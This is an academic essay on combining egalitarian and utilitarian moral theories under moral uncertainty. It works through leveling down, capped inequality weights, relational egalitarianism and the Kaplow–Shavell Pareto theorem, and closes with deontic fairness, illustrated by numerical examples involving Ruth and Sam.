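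This defense fits the three outcomes above only if equality has no weight whenever one outcome is Pareto superior, as conditional egalitarians hold. If equality always has some weight, it counts against ranking (14, 14, 50) above (10, 10, 10), and efficiency has to outweigh it. The egalitarian would then have to explain why efficiency always outweighs equality in such pairs but has no weight when someone loses even slightly.

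Cycles also make it hard to choose, because when all three outcomes are available, each is worse than another. Tungodden and Vallentyne suggest that a choice is irrational only if there is a better option that is not itself worse than any other. By this standard, all three choices are rational, including (10, 10, 10), which is worse for everyone than (14, 14, 50). A theory designed to respect the Pareto principle would thus permit a choice that violates even the principle's weak form.

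### Using these theories in a mixture

A cyclical theory doesn't give outcomes scores that a hedger could average. The Borda rule can still use such a theory, but each of the three outcomes in the cycle beats one rival and loses to the other, so the Paretian theory gives all three zero points. Oddly, even 1 percent credence in utilitarianism then decides how they are ranked.

Leximin does not cycle, but it has no scores either, because real numbers cannot represent a ranking that gives the worst-off person absolute priority and uses the others only to break ties. A hedger can approximate leximin by scoring each outcome by the welfare of its worst-off person. Raising Ruth and Sam by one unit each then adds 1 to this score and 2 to total welfare, so if this rise is worth the same on both theories, k is 2.

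| Option | Lowest welfare | Total welfare | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 4) | 4 | 14 | 14 − 6p |
| B (4, 4) | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| C (6, 6) | 6 | 12 | 12 |

A ranks above B whenever p is below 1, because the egalitarian theory is indifferent between them and utilitarianism favors A. C ranks above A when p exceeds 1/3. The mixture avoids leveling down but, unlike leximin, does not give Sam absolute priority. At p = 1/2, benefits to him count three times as much as benefits to Ruth, so a large enough gain for her can outweigh a loss for him.

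### Capping the inequality weight

With two people, twice the lowest welfare level equals total welfare minus the gap, so the score in the last example is T − λD with λ = 1. Such a two-person theory favors leveling down only when λ is greater than 1. An egalitarian can also choose a λ smaller than 1. This is a version of the response Barrett finds most promising, which lets total welfare count against equality even when interests conflict.

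Any λ between 1/3 and 1 still ranks C first and B last, but Ruth's loss now counts against an outcome. At λ = 0.9, a unit for Sam is worth 19 units for Ruth, so lowering Ruth's welfare to make the two equal is an improvement only if Sam gains more than 0.3. The outcome (4.01, 4.01) therefore ranks below A, whereas a conditional or Paretian egalitarian would rank it above A.

A capped theory also works well in a mixture. It gives each outcome a single score, so its rankings never cycle, and combining it with utilitarianism only further lowers the weight of inequality. A hedger who is confident in it can therefore rank C above A without ranking B above A.

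Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, discusses a measure that sits exactly at the cap. It multiplies total welfare by one minus inequality, where inequality is the sum of gaps divided by the largest sum possible for that total. The largest sum occurs when one person has everything, and it equals T(n − 1), so the measure simplifies to

T × (1 − D/(T(n − 1))) = T − D/(n − 1)

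A and B both score 8 on this measure, just as (1, 1) and (2, 1) both score 2 in Enflo's example. Like any theory exactly at the cap, it satisfies the weak Pareto principle but not the strong one. Any credence in utilitarianism breaks the tie in favor of A. Replacing this measure of inequality with the Gini coefficient gives Sen's function multiplied by n, which ranks A above B on its own.

The cap can leave equality with little weight. If λ is the same for populations of every size and the theory sums the gaps between people, the cap requires λ to be zero. Even when λ depends on the size of the population, the cap limits what an egalitarian can do for the worst off. Suppose Sam is worse off than 300 people who are all equally well off, and a policy would raise his welfare by one unit and lower everyone else's by 0.01 units. With λ at its cap of 1/300, the fall in total welfare lowers the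 score by 2 and the reduction in inequality raises it by only 1.01, so the egalitarian must oppose the policy. An egalitarian with λ = 0.02 would support it, but would also favor making the single best-off person worse off when nobody else gained.

Fleurbaey and colleagues show that changing the formula will not easily solve this problem. They consider two modest requirements. The first is that a gain to a worst-off person should outweigh sufficiently small losses to any number of the best off. The second is that large enough gains to everyone else should outweigh a small enough loss to one person. No ranking satisfies both requirements if it also satisfies the weak Pareto principle, contains no cycles, and stays the same when the population is duplicated.

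Giving up the last condition makes a compromise possible. In the geometric Gini, the best-off person has a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on, so the worst-off person's weight always exceeds everyone else's combined. Because all the weights are positive, this theory and its combination with utilitarianism both satisfy the strong Pareto principle. A and C tie at 18, ahead of B at 12. But the geometric Gini can change its ranking when the population is duplicated. It ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, yet ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. Someone who wants to avoid this will probably prefer to cap the weight on the sum of gaps divided by n.

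### Applying a Pareto filter afterwards

A hedger could leave the egalitarian theory as it is, combine the scores, and then apply the Pareto filter, which discards B when A is available. But the filter does not change the ranking. At p = 0.5 and λ = 3, the hedger would still have to welcome a natural disaster that turned A into B, while refusing to bring about the same change. That makes sense if the hedger's only objection to leveling down is that nobody should do it to Ruth, but if the hedger thinks B is a worse outcome, the ranking is still wrong.

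The hedger could correct the ranking itself by placing the Pareto-superior outcome higher in every pair that has one and keeping the combined scores for every other pair. The result is the same as conditional egalitarianism with a weight of pλ, and it has the same cycle through A, B and (3.5, 4.5). A similar cycle arises whenever B scores higher than A, because moving a small enough amount of welfare from Ruth to Sam in B gives an outcome that scores between the two. Sam gains compared with A and Ruth loses compared with B, so the combined scores still decide both comparisons. For two people, the corrected ranking is therefore transitive only when pλ is 1 or less, in which case the combined scores never put B above A even without the correction.

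The hedger can restore transitivity within each set of options by filtering the set, ranking the highest-scoring remaining option first, and repeating the procedure with the options not yet ranked. For A, B and (3.5, 4.5), this ranks (3.5, 4.5) first, A second and B last. But if A is removed, B ranks ahead of (3.5, 4.5), as it did when the filter applied only to choices.

Economists and philosophers usually exclude such reversals with contraction consistency, which requires that an option acceptable in a larger set remain acceptable in any smaller set that contains it. Tungodden and Vallentyne questioned this condition in 2004, and noted that without it Paretian egalitarianism remains a significant alternative to leximin. Their doubt is reasonable if one sees the filter as a rule about justification, since choosing B imposes a loss on Ruth without benefiting anyone, but only if A is available.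 This is a reason to treat the choice of B differently, but not a reason to think B is a better outcome when A is unavailable. A hedger who wants a ranking of outcomes would do better to cap λ.

### Whether the result differs from prioritarianism

Like prioritarianism, a capped egalitarian theory never favors leveling down and gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Enflo argues that the two views explain the goodness of outcomes differently but can always rank outcomes by the same measure.

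One of Enflo's arguments compares a minimal egalitarian condition with a minimal prioritarian one. Under the egalitarian condition, if two outcomes have the same total and differ only in the welfare of two people, the outcome with the smaller gap between those people is better. Under the prioritarian condition, raising a worse-off person is better than raising a better-off person by the same amount. Both conditions rank (10, 5) above (11, 4), the first because the total is the same and the gap is smaller, and the second because, starting from A, the extra unit goes to Sam instead of Ruth. Enflo proves that the conditions are equivalent and argues that each is enough to qualify a measure as egalitarian or prioritarian.

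The strong pluralist theory with λ = 3 satisfies both conditions, although it ranks B above A. Enflo does not think this disqualifies it as a prioritarian measure. The Pareto principle already separates strong from moderate egalitarians, and Enflo sees no good reason to use it also to separate egalitarians from prioritarians. Counting the theory as prioritarian requires a broader idea of prioritarianism than Parfit's. Enflo calls Parfit's version impersonal because it compares a person's welfare with higher levels that person could have had. A personal version compares a person's welfare with that of others, and the weight of a benefit can depend on the recipient's rank.

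Level sensitivity, the idea that inequality is worse when people are badly off, does not distinguish the views either. Moving from (5, 5) to (3, 7) lowers the square-root theory's score by about 0.094, while moving from (50, 50) to (48, 52) lowers it by only 0.003. A capped egalitarian who uses D counts the two changes as equally bad. But Enflo points out that Temkin has proposed a level-sensitive egalitarianism, and that rank-based forms of prioritarianism are not level-sensitive.

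Temkin and John Broome hold that egalitarianism and prioritarianism rank outcomes differently. In *Equality, priority or what?*, Temkin (2003) argues that prioritarianism is no substitute for egalitarianism. According to Barrett, Broome attributes the difference to separability, the condition that adding or removing people whom a choice does not affect never changes the ranking. Prioritarians accept this condition, and on Broome's view egalitarians do not.

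We can apply this test by setting λ at 0.4, which is below the cap for both two and three people, and adding a third person, Una, whose welfare is 20 whichever option the hedger chooses.

| Option | Egalitarian score without Una | Egalitarian score with Una at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A (10, 4) | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| C (6, 6) | 12 | 20.8 |

C ranks higher than A without Una, but A ranks higher when she is included, because taking 4 units from Ruth then also widens the gap between Ruth and Una. No prioritarian theory of the form g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … can reverse its ranking this way, since Una adds the same amount, g(20), to both scores.

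Enflo replies that a personal prioritarian can use a measure that depends on relations between people, so that Una's welfare affects how much priority Ruth and Sam receive. An egalitarian could also use a separable measure. Enflo thinks there would be a reason against this only if a measure's form had to show what makes outcomes good, and doubts that it must. The disagreement is therefore largely about which theories should be called "prioritarian." Both sides can accept that every prioritarian ranking matches total welfare minus some measure of inequality, and that the theory with λ = 0.4 violates separability.

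Unlike prioritarianism in Parfit's sense, the capped theory lets Una's presence affect the ranking of A and C. With k = 1, a hedger with 90 percent credence in the capped theory and 10 percent in utilitarianism still ranks C above A without Una and A above C with her. Someone who thinks that Una's welfare has no bearing on a choice between Ruth and Sam therefore has a reason to move credence from the capped theory to a prioritarian one.

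## Relational egalitarianism in the combination

The egalitarian theories discussed so far, revised or not, measure inequality by the gaps between people's welfare levels. Relational egalitarians care about how people relate to one another, so a gap in welfare concerns them only if it reflects or causes a hierarchy. They need not think that B (4, 4) is better than A (10, 4) in any respect. If Ruth never had power over Sam, lowering her welfare does not change their relationship.

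### What relational egalitarians value

In *Equality, efficiency and hierarchy in the workplace*, Motchoulski (2024) writes that relational egalitarians increasingly agree on three things that matter in a relationship. The first is power, which is each person's formal and informal influence over decisions. The second is status, which includes respect, courtesy and other forms of recognition. The third is consideration, which is how far decision-makers take each person's interests into account.

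Relational egalitarians don't have to oppose every hierarchy. Wolff notes in *Equality and Hierarchy* that liberal egalitarians often defend hierarchies of esteem, which lead only to praise or admiration for a person's qualities. Many also accept unequal status and rewards when these serve a good social purpose and everyone has a genuinely equal opportunity to obtain them. Wolff finds hierarchies between groups more troubling.

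Because of this focus on relationships, relational egalitarians seemed not to need to worry that equality might reduce people's welfare. In Parfit's example of two halves of the world that do not know of each other, neither half can dominate or look down on the other, so a relational egalitarian does not object to the inequality between them.

A relational theory can still rank outcomes. *Relational Egalitarianism* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2021) applies Parfit's distinction between telic and deontic views to relational egalitarianism. The telic form evaluates outcomes by the social relations they contain, while the deontic form concerns how people ought to treat one another. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that the telic relational form "might be less vulnerable" to the leveling-down objection than telic distributive egalitarianism, and the case of Ruth and Sam supports this. But he does not think the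 relational form can replace the distributive one. Some concerns about justice between generations fit the distributive form better, so egalitarians should accept several kinds of egalitarianism at once.

In *Cosmopolitanism and Social Equality*, Cossette-Lefebvre (2022) discusses Lippert-Rasmussen's distinction between a negative version of the telic relational view, on which social inequality is bad in itself, and a positive version, on which social equality is good in itself. The two versions have different implications for people who have no relationships. Cossette-Lefebvre compares a world of self-sufficient people who live independently with a world in which everyone relates to others as equals. Neither world contains social inequality, so they are equally good on the negative version, but the world with equal relationships is better on the positive version.

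### How efficiency brings the problem back

Motchoulski argues that relational egalitarians must account for welfare losses after all, because hierarchy can make firms more productive. The economist Ronald Coase explained that people who trade independently spend time and effort finding partners and agreeing on terms, and that a firm saves some of these transaction costs by letting managers decide. Competition favors firms with lower costs. A more equal firm may therefore produce less from the same resources, which leaves some people worse off.

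An egalitarian could try to limit the cost by making only the top of the firm democratic, so that workers vote on corporate policy but the managers below stay in place. Motchoulski doubts that this is enough, because workers spend much of their lives under rules about breaks, shifts and assignments, and a low-level manager or a colleague can dominate them just as an owner can. Deciding these matters collectively as well would take more time and cost more.

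Motchoulski argues that efficiency gives relational egalitarians a reason to tolerate some workplace hierarchy, but does not justify that hierarchy. To tolerate something is to leave it alone despite having a strong reason to think it deficient, as when someone does not interfere with a religious practice they think harms the believer. How much hierarchy egalitarians should tolerate depends on how much welfare it produces, who benefits and how badly off those people would otherwise be. They should tolerate a great deal of hierarchy in producing medicine during a public health emergency, and much less when the gains go mainly to people who are already well off.

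A more ambitious argument for toleration is that workers could not cooperate without hierarchy. Motchoulski models this as a game in which two workers each choose to lead or follow. Someone who leads alone gains status, but if both try to lead, they fight and both are harmed. Such fights are rare when everyone knows who would win. A reform that only partly displaced the old ranks could make the winner less predictable, causing conflict without achieving equality. The utilitarian and relational theories would then both rank the reform below the status quo, and so would any mixture that respects theory unanimity. Motchoulski replies that self-interest, the habit of obeying the law and a sense of obligation also keep people in firms cooperating, so reform will usually reduce efficiency somewhat without ending cooperation.

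Motchoulski thinks most firms are more hierarchical than egalitarians should accept for the sake of efficiency. In Germany, employees of sufficiently large firms elect works councils, which take part in decisions about hours, safety and dismissals. Motchoulski cites studies that found this system, called codetermination, increased productivity. A gain in both equality and efficiency involves no trade-off, so Motchoulski then imagines that codetermination lowered Germany's GDP per person by one dollar, with the loss spread evenly, and prevented 100,000 instances of workplace domination. Motchoulski thinks the gain in equality would be worth this loss.

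If domination makes workers' lives worse, the people who escape it gain far more than they lose, and the case is an ordinary trade-off between people's interests. But if equality also has value apart from its effects on welfare, it could be worth taking a dollar from each person even if everyone ended up worse off overall. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved that this implication is very hard to avoid.

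### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, consider functions that give a score F(x) to every complete description of the world, x. Write uᵢ(x) for the welfare of person i in x. A function depends only on welfare if it can be written as

F(x) = W(u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x))

Kaplow and Shavell call all such functions welfarist, using the word more broadly than the earlier sections do. Total welfare minus λD is welfarist in their sense, even when λ is high enough to favor leveling down, because it depends only on people's welfare levels. Their theorem is about functions that also depend on something else, such as whether punishments fit crimes or whether one person has power over another.

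The theorem says that every such function violates the weak Pareto principle, given two assumptions:

- **Continuity.** There is some good that everyone is better off having more of, and small enough changes in its amount change F by as little as we like.
- **Independence.** The ranking of two options does not depend on which other options are available, and it contains no cycles. Someone who thinks X is morally superior to Y, and Y to Z, cannot also think that Z is superior to X.

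A single function F satisfies independence automatically, because it gives each option one number and numbers cannot form a cycle.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000) illustrate the proof in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* with corrective justice, the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims.

1. Since F does not depend only on welfare, there must be two regimes, Fair and Unfair, that give each person the same welfare but receive different scores. Let F(Fair) be higher by an amount δ. In Fair, for instance, wrongdoers compensate their victims. In Unfair, they pay higher fines instead and social insurance covers the victims, so nobody's welfare differs.
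2. Unfair-II is the same as Unfair except for a tiny saving in administrative costs, which everyone shares equally. By continuity, a small enough saving raises the score by less than δ. Fair therefore still scores higher than Unfair-II.
3. Everyone is better off in Unfair-II than in Unfair, and everyone is equally well off in Unfair and Fair. So everyone is better off in Unfair-II than in Fair.

F ranks Fair above Unfair-II even though Fair is worse for every person, which violates weak Pareto.

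The same argument applies to hierarchy. Imagine two firms in which Ruth and Sam each have a welfare level of 6. In one, Ruth gives Sam orders, and in the other they decide everything together. A relational theory that values equality apart from its effects on welfare ranks the equal firm higher. If we raise both welfare levels in the hierarchical firm by a small enough amount, the theory still ranks the equal firm higher, even though it is now worse for both of them.

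Kaplow and Shavell also sketch an argument that starts from a larger and more ordinary trade-off than this tiny loss, which may seem too artificial to worry about. Suppose the hierarchical firm gives Ruth 9 and Sam 5, the equal firm gives them 6 each, and a relational theory favors the equal firm. Sam is better off there, so the Pareto principles do not apply. Now suppose the hierarchical firm gives Ruth and Sam 7 each, with Ruth still in charge. If the theory favored the equal firm because of its equal relationships, it should still do so, since total welfare in the hierarchical firm is still 14, even though the equal firm is now worse for both people.

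Kaplow and Shavell say that this version needs stronger assumptions. Relational egalitarians could question whether Ruth's authority over Sam would be equally objectionable if he were as well off as she is. Motchoulski notes that many of them favor a more equal distribution of goods because it supports equal relationships.

Continuity is not needed in what Kaplow and Shavell call symmetric cases, where everyone is in the same position, because whatever lowers overall welfare in these cases must lower each person's welfare by the same amount. If Ruth and Sam are equally likely to become the manager of a firm that gives the manager 9 and the worker 7, each can expect 8. A theory that instead chooses an equal firm with 6 for each makes both worse off in expectation.

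### How much welfare the mixture gives up

Suppose a relational theory scores an outcome by total welfare T and subtracts s if the outcome contains a hierarchy. Let H be 1 for a hierarchical firm and 0 for an equal one. If a person has credence p in this theory and the rest in utilitarianism, and k is 1, then

EC = p(T − sH) + (1 − p)T = T − psH

The mixture ranks the equal firm higher whenever equality reduces total welfare by less than ps. For example, s might be 10, and a hierarchical firm might give Ruth 9 and Sam 7, while an equal one gives each of them 6.

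| Firm | Utilitarian score | Relational score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (9, 7) | 16 | 6 | 16 − 10p |
| Equal (6, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The equal firm ranks higher when p is above 0.4, although Ruth has 3 fewer units of welfare there and Sam has 1 fewer. These welfare levels already include any harm Sam suffers from taking orders, so the ranking violates even the weak Pareto principle.

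A person with less credence in the relational theory would keep the hierarchical firm in this example but would still accept smaller losses. At p = 0.1, the mixture accepts any total loss below 1, and at p = 0.01, any total loss below 0.1. With a credence of only 1 percent, the person would rank the equal firm at (6, 6) above a hierarchical firm at (6.04, 6.04). Changing the exchange rate does not prevent this. For any positive k, the mixture accepts every total loss smaller than

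pks/(1 − p + pk)

which is above zero whenever p is.

Combining telic egalitarianism with utilitarianism, by contrast, violates Pareto only above a threshold credence. Each unit that Ruth loses closes one unit of the gap, so a smaller loss also brings a smaller gain in equality. On the relational theory, abolishing a hierarchy is worth s however small the welfare loss. Lowering p can therefore eliminate the Pareto violations that come from telic egalitarianism, but it only reduces the size of those that come from the relational theory. However, the relational theory never favors lowering Ruth from 10 to 4 when this doesn't change how she and Sam relate to each other.

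How often a hedger would face one of these choices depends on how much reducing hierarchy lowers welfare. Suppose hierarchy comes in degrees, removing any part of it lowers welfare in proportion, and complete equality lowers welfare by 4 units. Halving the hierarchy then lowers welfare by 2 units and is worth 5p when s is 10, so the mixture favors it only when p is above 0.4, the same threshold as for complete equality. Violations at lower credences require reforms that lower welfare less for the same reduction in hierarchy. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem shows that such options are conceivable, but it doesn't show that anyone will encounter them. A reform that doesn't lower welfare, which the evidence on German codetermination suggests is possible, does not conflict with the Pareto principle.

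It is also hard to say what s should be. Motchoulski borrows Amartya Sen's method for ranking some options when we know only upper and lower limits on the relative importance of two values. One option ranks above another if it is better at every ratio within those limits. If s is between 5 and 20 and p is 0.5, then ps is between 2.5 and 10. Equality reduces welfare by 4 units in the example, which falls within this range, so the mixture does not rank the two firms. It still favors equality whenever the welfare loss is below 2.5, even if everyone shares in the loss. Only a lower limit of zero would remove these verdicts, and that limit might be appropriate for the kinds of hierarchy that Wolff says egalitarians often defend.

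The theory in the example penalizes hierarchy but gives no credit for equal relationships, so it can favor ending a relationship. If Ruth and Sam could work alone and have 5 each, the mixture would rank this above the hierarchical firm when p was above 0.6. The equal firm would be better still, but if nobody could make it work, a person with p = 0.7 would close the business, and Ruth would lose 4 units and Sam would lose 2. Closing it would be a relational counterpart to leveling down, because it would remove an inequality without improving anyone's life.

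A purely positive theory that added 10 for an equal firm and nothing for the other options would never favor closing the hierarchical firm in this case. But Kaplow and Shavell's theorem applies to this theory too. A hedger with 1 percent credence in it would rank an equal firm at (6, 6) above working alone at (6.04, 6.04). Lippert-Rasmussen's graded version of the positive view gives positive value to relationships that fall slightly short of equality and negative value to those that fall far short, so it could still favor ending a very unequal relationship.

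### The dispute over what the theorem proves

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) objected to the theorem's scope in a comment under the same title. They accepted that it holds for a single society whose members have fixed utility functions. But social choice theorists usually understand welfarism as a stronger view, on which the same ranking of welfare distributions applies whatever utility functions people have. Deriving that view from the Pareto principle requires further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

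For example, one country might rank policies by total welfare, while another might give priority to the worst off because of its history of caste. Neither would ever prefer a policy that was worse for all its citizens. Facts other than welfare would still matter, because each country's history would determine which ranking it used.

In a reply with the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) wrote "we agree, but it is irrelevant" to the purpose of their article. They were criticizing people who judge policies within one society partly by something other than welfare. If two regimes have identical welfare but punishments fit the crimes in only one of them, someone who thinks punishments should fit crimes is not indifferent between them. Letting different societies use different welfare-based rankings would not satisfy this person.

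This proposal would not satisfy a relational egalitarian either. It would give extra weight to the worst-off citizens of the country with a history of caste, but it would still rate a hierarchical firm and an equal firm as equally good if both were at (6, 6). The choice between two firms for Ruth and Sam also involves only one society, so the objection does not change the result for the mixture.

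Kaplow and Shavell use the theorem to support their view that legal scholars should evaluate laws solely by their effects on welfare. In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, the legal scholar Taggart (2016) argues that the theorem gives no independent reason to accept any part of that view. This seems right about someone who believes, like Motchoulski, that equality can be worth a dollar from everyone, and who would believe it even if nobody gained any welfare in return. Such a person has already rejected weak Pareto, so the theorem raises no new problem for them. It is more of a problem for people who accept weak Pareto and also give hierarchy some weight of its own, since they have to give up one or the other or deny one of the theorem's assumptions.

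### Whether hierarchy is bad for people

A relational egalitarian can avoid the conflict by holding that hierarchy is bad only because it lowers welfare. O'Neill lists servility and loss of self-respect among its effects, and these plausibly make a life go worse. Suppose Sam's welfare of 7 in the hierarchical firm leaves out a 2-unit harm from being under Ruth's authority. His true level is then 5, so he is better off in the equal firm, and preferring that firm is not a Pareto violation.

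If that harm is all that is wrong with the hierarchy, s is zero and the relational theory gives the same scores as utilitarianism. Both give the hierarchical firm 14 and the equal firm 12, and they would favor the equal firm only if the harm were greater than 4. If something else is wrong with hierarchy, s is above zero and the conflict returns. Higher pay could raise Sam's welfare to slightly above 6, even with the harm included, and the mixture would still favor the equal firm as long as the total welfare lost by choosing it was below ps.

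Cossette-Lefebvre thinks relational egalitarians should not value equality merely as a means to welfare, because they would then have no objection to hierarchies that left people just as well off. Cossette-Lefebvre instead proposes that social equality is good for people in a way that does not depend on its effect on their welfare. Similarly, being slandered behind one's back might be bad for a person who never feels the consequences.

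This suggests applying the Pareto principle to everything that is good for a person, including goods other than welfare. Suppose that, if the relational theory is true, Ruth and Sam each lose 5 units of non-welfare good by working in a hierarchy. With p at 0.5, the expected loss to each is 2.5. The hierarchical firm is then worth 6.5 to Ruth and 4.5 to Sam in expectation, while the equal firm is worth 6 to each. The equal firm still has the higher combined score, 12 to 11, but choosing it now makes Sam better off and Ruth worse off in expectation.

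The same holds whenever s consists entirely of costs to particular people. The combined score is then the sum of what each person can expect, so an option with a higher score must be better in expectation for at least one of them. A skeptic can still object that the equal firm is worse for both people if utilitarianism is true. The hedger can answer that he is uncertain whether it is worse for them. Someone who thinks hierarchy is bad even when it is bad for nobody cannot give this answer.

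### Letting people waive equality

Another way to avoid the conflict is to use social equality only to break ties. An equal firm at (6, 6) would then rank above a hierarchical firm at (6, 6), but below one at (6.01, 6.01). Chang (2000) points out in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* that such a tie-breaker satisfies both the Pareto principle and independence. It violates continuity, because an arbitrarily small gain for everyone outweighs any amount of unfairness. Kaplow and Shavell reply that they would not take seriously a notion of fairness that a fraction of a cent could override. A theory that valued a trillion units of fairness no more than one unit of cost would still satisfy continuity and so violate Pareto.

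A tie-breaking theory also contributes almost nothing to a mixture because, like the second stage of the sufficientarian rule, it cannot be part of the weighted sum. A hedger could apply it only when the combined scores tie.

Chang defends a theory that gives fairness more influence. It first identifies the fairest available option, and it ranks another option higher only if that option is Pareto superior. People have a right to the fairest option, but they can waive that right if they all prefer something else. Suppose an equal firm at (6, 6) is the fairest option. A hierarchical firm at (9, 7) ranks higher because Ruth and Sam would both agree to it. A hierarchical firm at (12, 5) ranks lower because Sam would refuse it, however much Ruth gained.

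Kaplow and Shavell find this discontinuity as objectionable as the tie-breaker's. People who give one consideration absolute priority usually put fairness before cost, but here even the smallest cost saving comes before fairness. Chang answers that cost takes priority only when everyone would benefit and so would agree to set fairness aside. In all other cases, fairness takes priority over welfare.

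Chang's theory also violates independence. With an equal firm available, (9, 7) ranks above (12, 5). If nobody can create an equal firm, both remaining options are hierarchical, and a theory that then goes by total welfare will rank (12, 5) higher, by 17 to 16. Kaplow and Shavell call violations of independence absurd. Chang thinks they make sense if people can waive their claims, because what someone would agree to depends on what they could otherwise insist on, and Sam can insist on an equal firm only if one is possible.

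A hedger could use a version of this theory that subtracts 10 for a hierarchy unless it is Pareto superior to the available equal firm. Both this theory and utilitarianism rank (9, 7) above (6, 6), so the mixture does too, at any credence. If the hierarchical firm gives Ruth 9 and Sam 5.99, the penalty applies, and the mixture ranks the equal firm higher once p exceeds about 0.3. The hedger therefore gives some weight to Sam's objection without choosing an option that is worse for both people than another available one. But at any p above 0.1, the hedger's ranking of (12, 5) and (9, 7) depends on whether an equal firm is possible.

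## Deontic egalitarianism in the combination

Chang's theory gives people a right to the fairest option, which they can waive. Deontic egalitarians also base equality on what people can claim from one another, rather than on its making outcomes better. They therefore need not say that B (4, 4) is better than A (10, 4) in any respect, which answers the leveling-down objection in its original form. But to average the egalitarian duty with utilitarianism, a hedger has to assign it a number, and doing so can reintroduce leveling down.

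### How a duty of equality avoids the objection

Deontic egalitarians, as Parfit describes them, object to how someone produced an inequality, not to the resulting state of affairs. They can believe that we have a reason to remove inequality only when this benefits the worse off, or that Sam has a claim to rise to Ruth's level but no claim that anyone bring Ruth down to his.

A drawback of this answer is that when two halves of the world do not know of each other, a deontic egalitarian cannot say that the inequality between them makes the world worse, because nobody has done wrong. The reason to redistribute may disappear too. Parfit imagines that we are about to share out some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. If equality mattered only as a way to avoid favoritism, there would be nothing to correct, because favoritism did not cause the inequality.

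Lippert-Rasmussen argues that deontic egalitarianism does not necessarily avoid the leveling-down objection. Parfit claims only that it can, and whether it does depends on the content of the duty. O'Neill quotes T. M. Scanlon's proposal that an agent who must respond to equal claims from every member of a group must give each the same level of benefit, absent special justification. If zero counts as a level of benefit, the agent can fulfill this duty by giving nobody anything. A duty only to raise the worse off never has this result.

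O'Neill also thinks that the most plausible egalitarian views, which object to effects of inequality such as domination, are neither telic nor deontic in Parfit's sense. People who hold these views reject the telic claim that inequality is bad in itself, but unlike deontic egalitarians, they think it can be bad even when nobody has acted unjustly. If an earthquake ruins one group and leaves it dependent on its neighbors, the resulting domination is bad whatever caused the inequality. O'Neill grants that such a view is telic in a broad sense, because its holders value certain social relations for their own sake. It might also count as deontic if the deepest reason for valuing those relations is what we owe to people as a matter of respect.

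A hedger therefore can't tell from the label "deontic egalitarianism" how to include a theory in the mixture. If domination is bad wherever it occurs, according to the theory, the hedger subtracts a penalty from the outcome's score, as with the relational theories discussed earlier. If the theory's objection is instead to how someone treats Ruth and Sam, the penalty comes off the act's score, so two acts with the same outcome can have different scores.

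### Giving the duty a number

Suppose Ruth and Sam have equal claims to a single indivisible good, which would give either of them 10 units of welfare. If the hedger gives it to Ruth without justification, the deontic theory subtracts a penalty w. Giving it to nobody scores 0 on both theories. If p is the credence in the deontic theory and k is 1, giving the good to Ruth has an expected choiceworthiness of

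p(10 − w) + (1 − p)10 = 10 − pw

Under the mixture, giving the good to nobody is better than giving it to Ruth once pw exceeds 10, which for w = 25 means p above 0.4. At p = 0.5, giving the good to Ruth scores −2.5, so the hedger gives it to nobody, even though Ruth would have gained 10 units and Sam gets nothing either way.

John Broome's theory of fairness shows why someone might accept such a penalty. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, takes its core principle to be that we should treat equal claims equally. Withholding the good from both Ruth and Sam satisfies this principle perfectly, while giving it to only one of them does not. But Broome also holds that claims ought to be satisfied and that benefits matter, so he does not conclude that we should always withhold the good. A doctor who can treat either one patient or two others should certainly treat someone, even though treating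 nobody is the only perfectly fair option. Piller remarks that Broome "consequentialises" fairness by weighing a deontological principle against other goods, much as a hedger does by choosing a value for w.

The results depend on how the penalty w varies with the size of the good. If w is always 25, a hedger with p = 0.01 would still waste any good worth less than 0.25 units. A fixed penalty produces some Pareto violation at every positive credence, as one would expect from Kaplow and Shavell's theorem. If w is always 2.5 times the value of the good, the threshold is 0.4 for goods of every size, and a hedger whose credence is below 0.4 never wastes a good. The proportional penalty seems more plausible, since favoritism in allocating a kidney is more serious than in allocating a sandwich.

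### Letting a lottery decide

With a fair lottery, the hedger no longer has to choose between favoring Ruth and wasting the good. Parfit notes that when a good is indivisible, justice may require only a procedure that gives everyone an equal chance of receiving it. On this procedural view, a lottery removes the whole penalty and scores 10 on both theories. If running the lottery uses up no welfare, the mixture ranks it first at any positive credence. If it uses up one unit of welfare and w is 25, it ranks above giving the good directly to Ruth only when p is above 0.04.

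On Broome's theory, a lottery is only second best. It treats Ruth and Sam equally by giving them the same chance, but one of them still ends up with nothing. Suppose the lottery reduces the penalty from 25 to 12:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontic score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the good to Ruth | 10 | −15 | 10 − 25p |
| Hold a fair lottery | 10 | −2 | 10 − 12p |
| Give it to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

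Giving the good to nobody now ranks first only when p is above about 0.83. If the lottery left a penalty of 10 or less, giving the good to nobody would never rank first.

Piller thinks people sometimes prefer withholding a good to holding a lottery for it. Children who want different Sunday outings may choose to stay at home rather than see a sibling win the draw, and two competing firms may prefer that a public resource go to neither of them. On Broome's theory, the children have a valid point about fairness. But these examples only weakly support wasting the good in Ruth and Sam's case. A firm that loses the draw falls behind its competitor, so withholding the resource benefits the firm that would have lost and is not a pure waste.

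The lottery also shows that a deontic theory cannot assess a choice by final welfare alone. If Ruth wins, she and Sam have the same welfare as if the hedger had simply given her the good. The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case against Harsanyi, as Piller recounts. Under expected utility theory, a lottery between two equally good outcomes is as good as either outcome, yet a lottery seems fairer than handing the good to either person. To give the lottery a higher score, the hedger must score the procedure itself or include how Ruth got the good in the description of the outcome.

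### When someone already has the good

Suppose Ruth already has the good, Sam can no longer use it, and the hedger can only leave it with her or destroy it. The possible welfare levels are the same as when the hedger was deciding whether to give it to her. Withholding the good and destroying it are therefore equivalent under a telic theory based only on welfare levels. A deontic theory can include a constraint against harming people, with a penalty c for destroying the good but not for withholding it.

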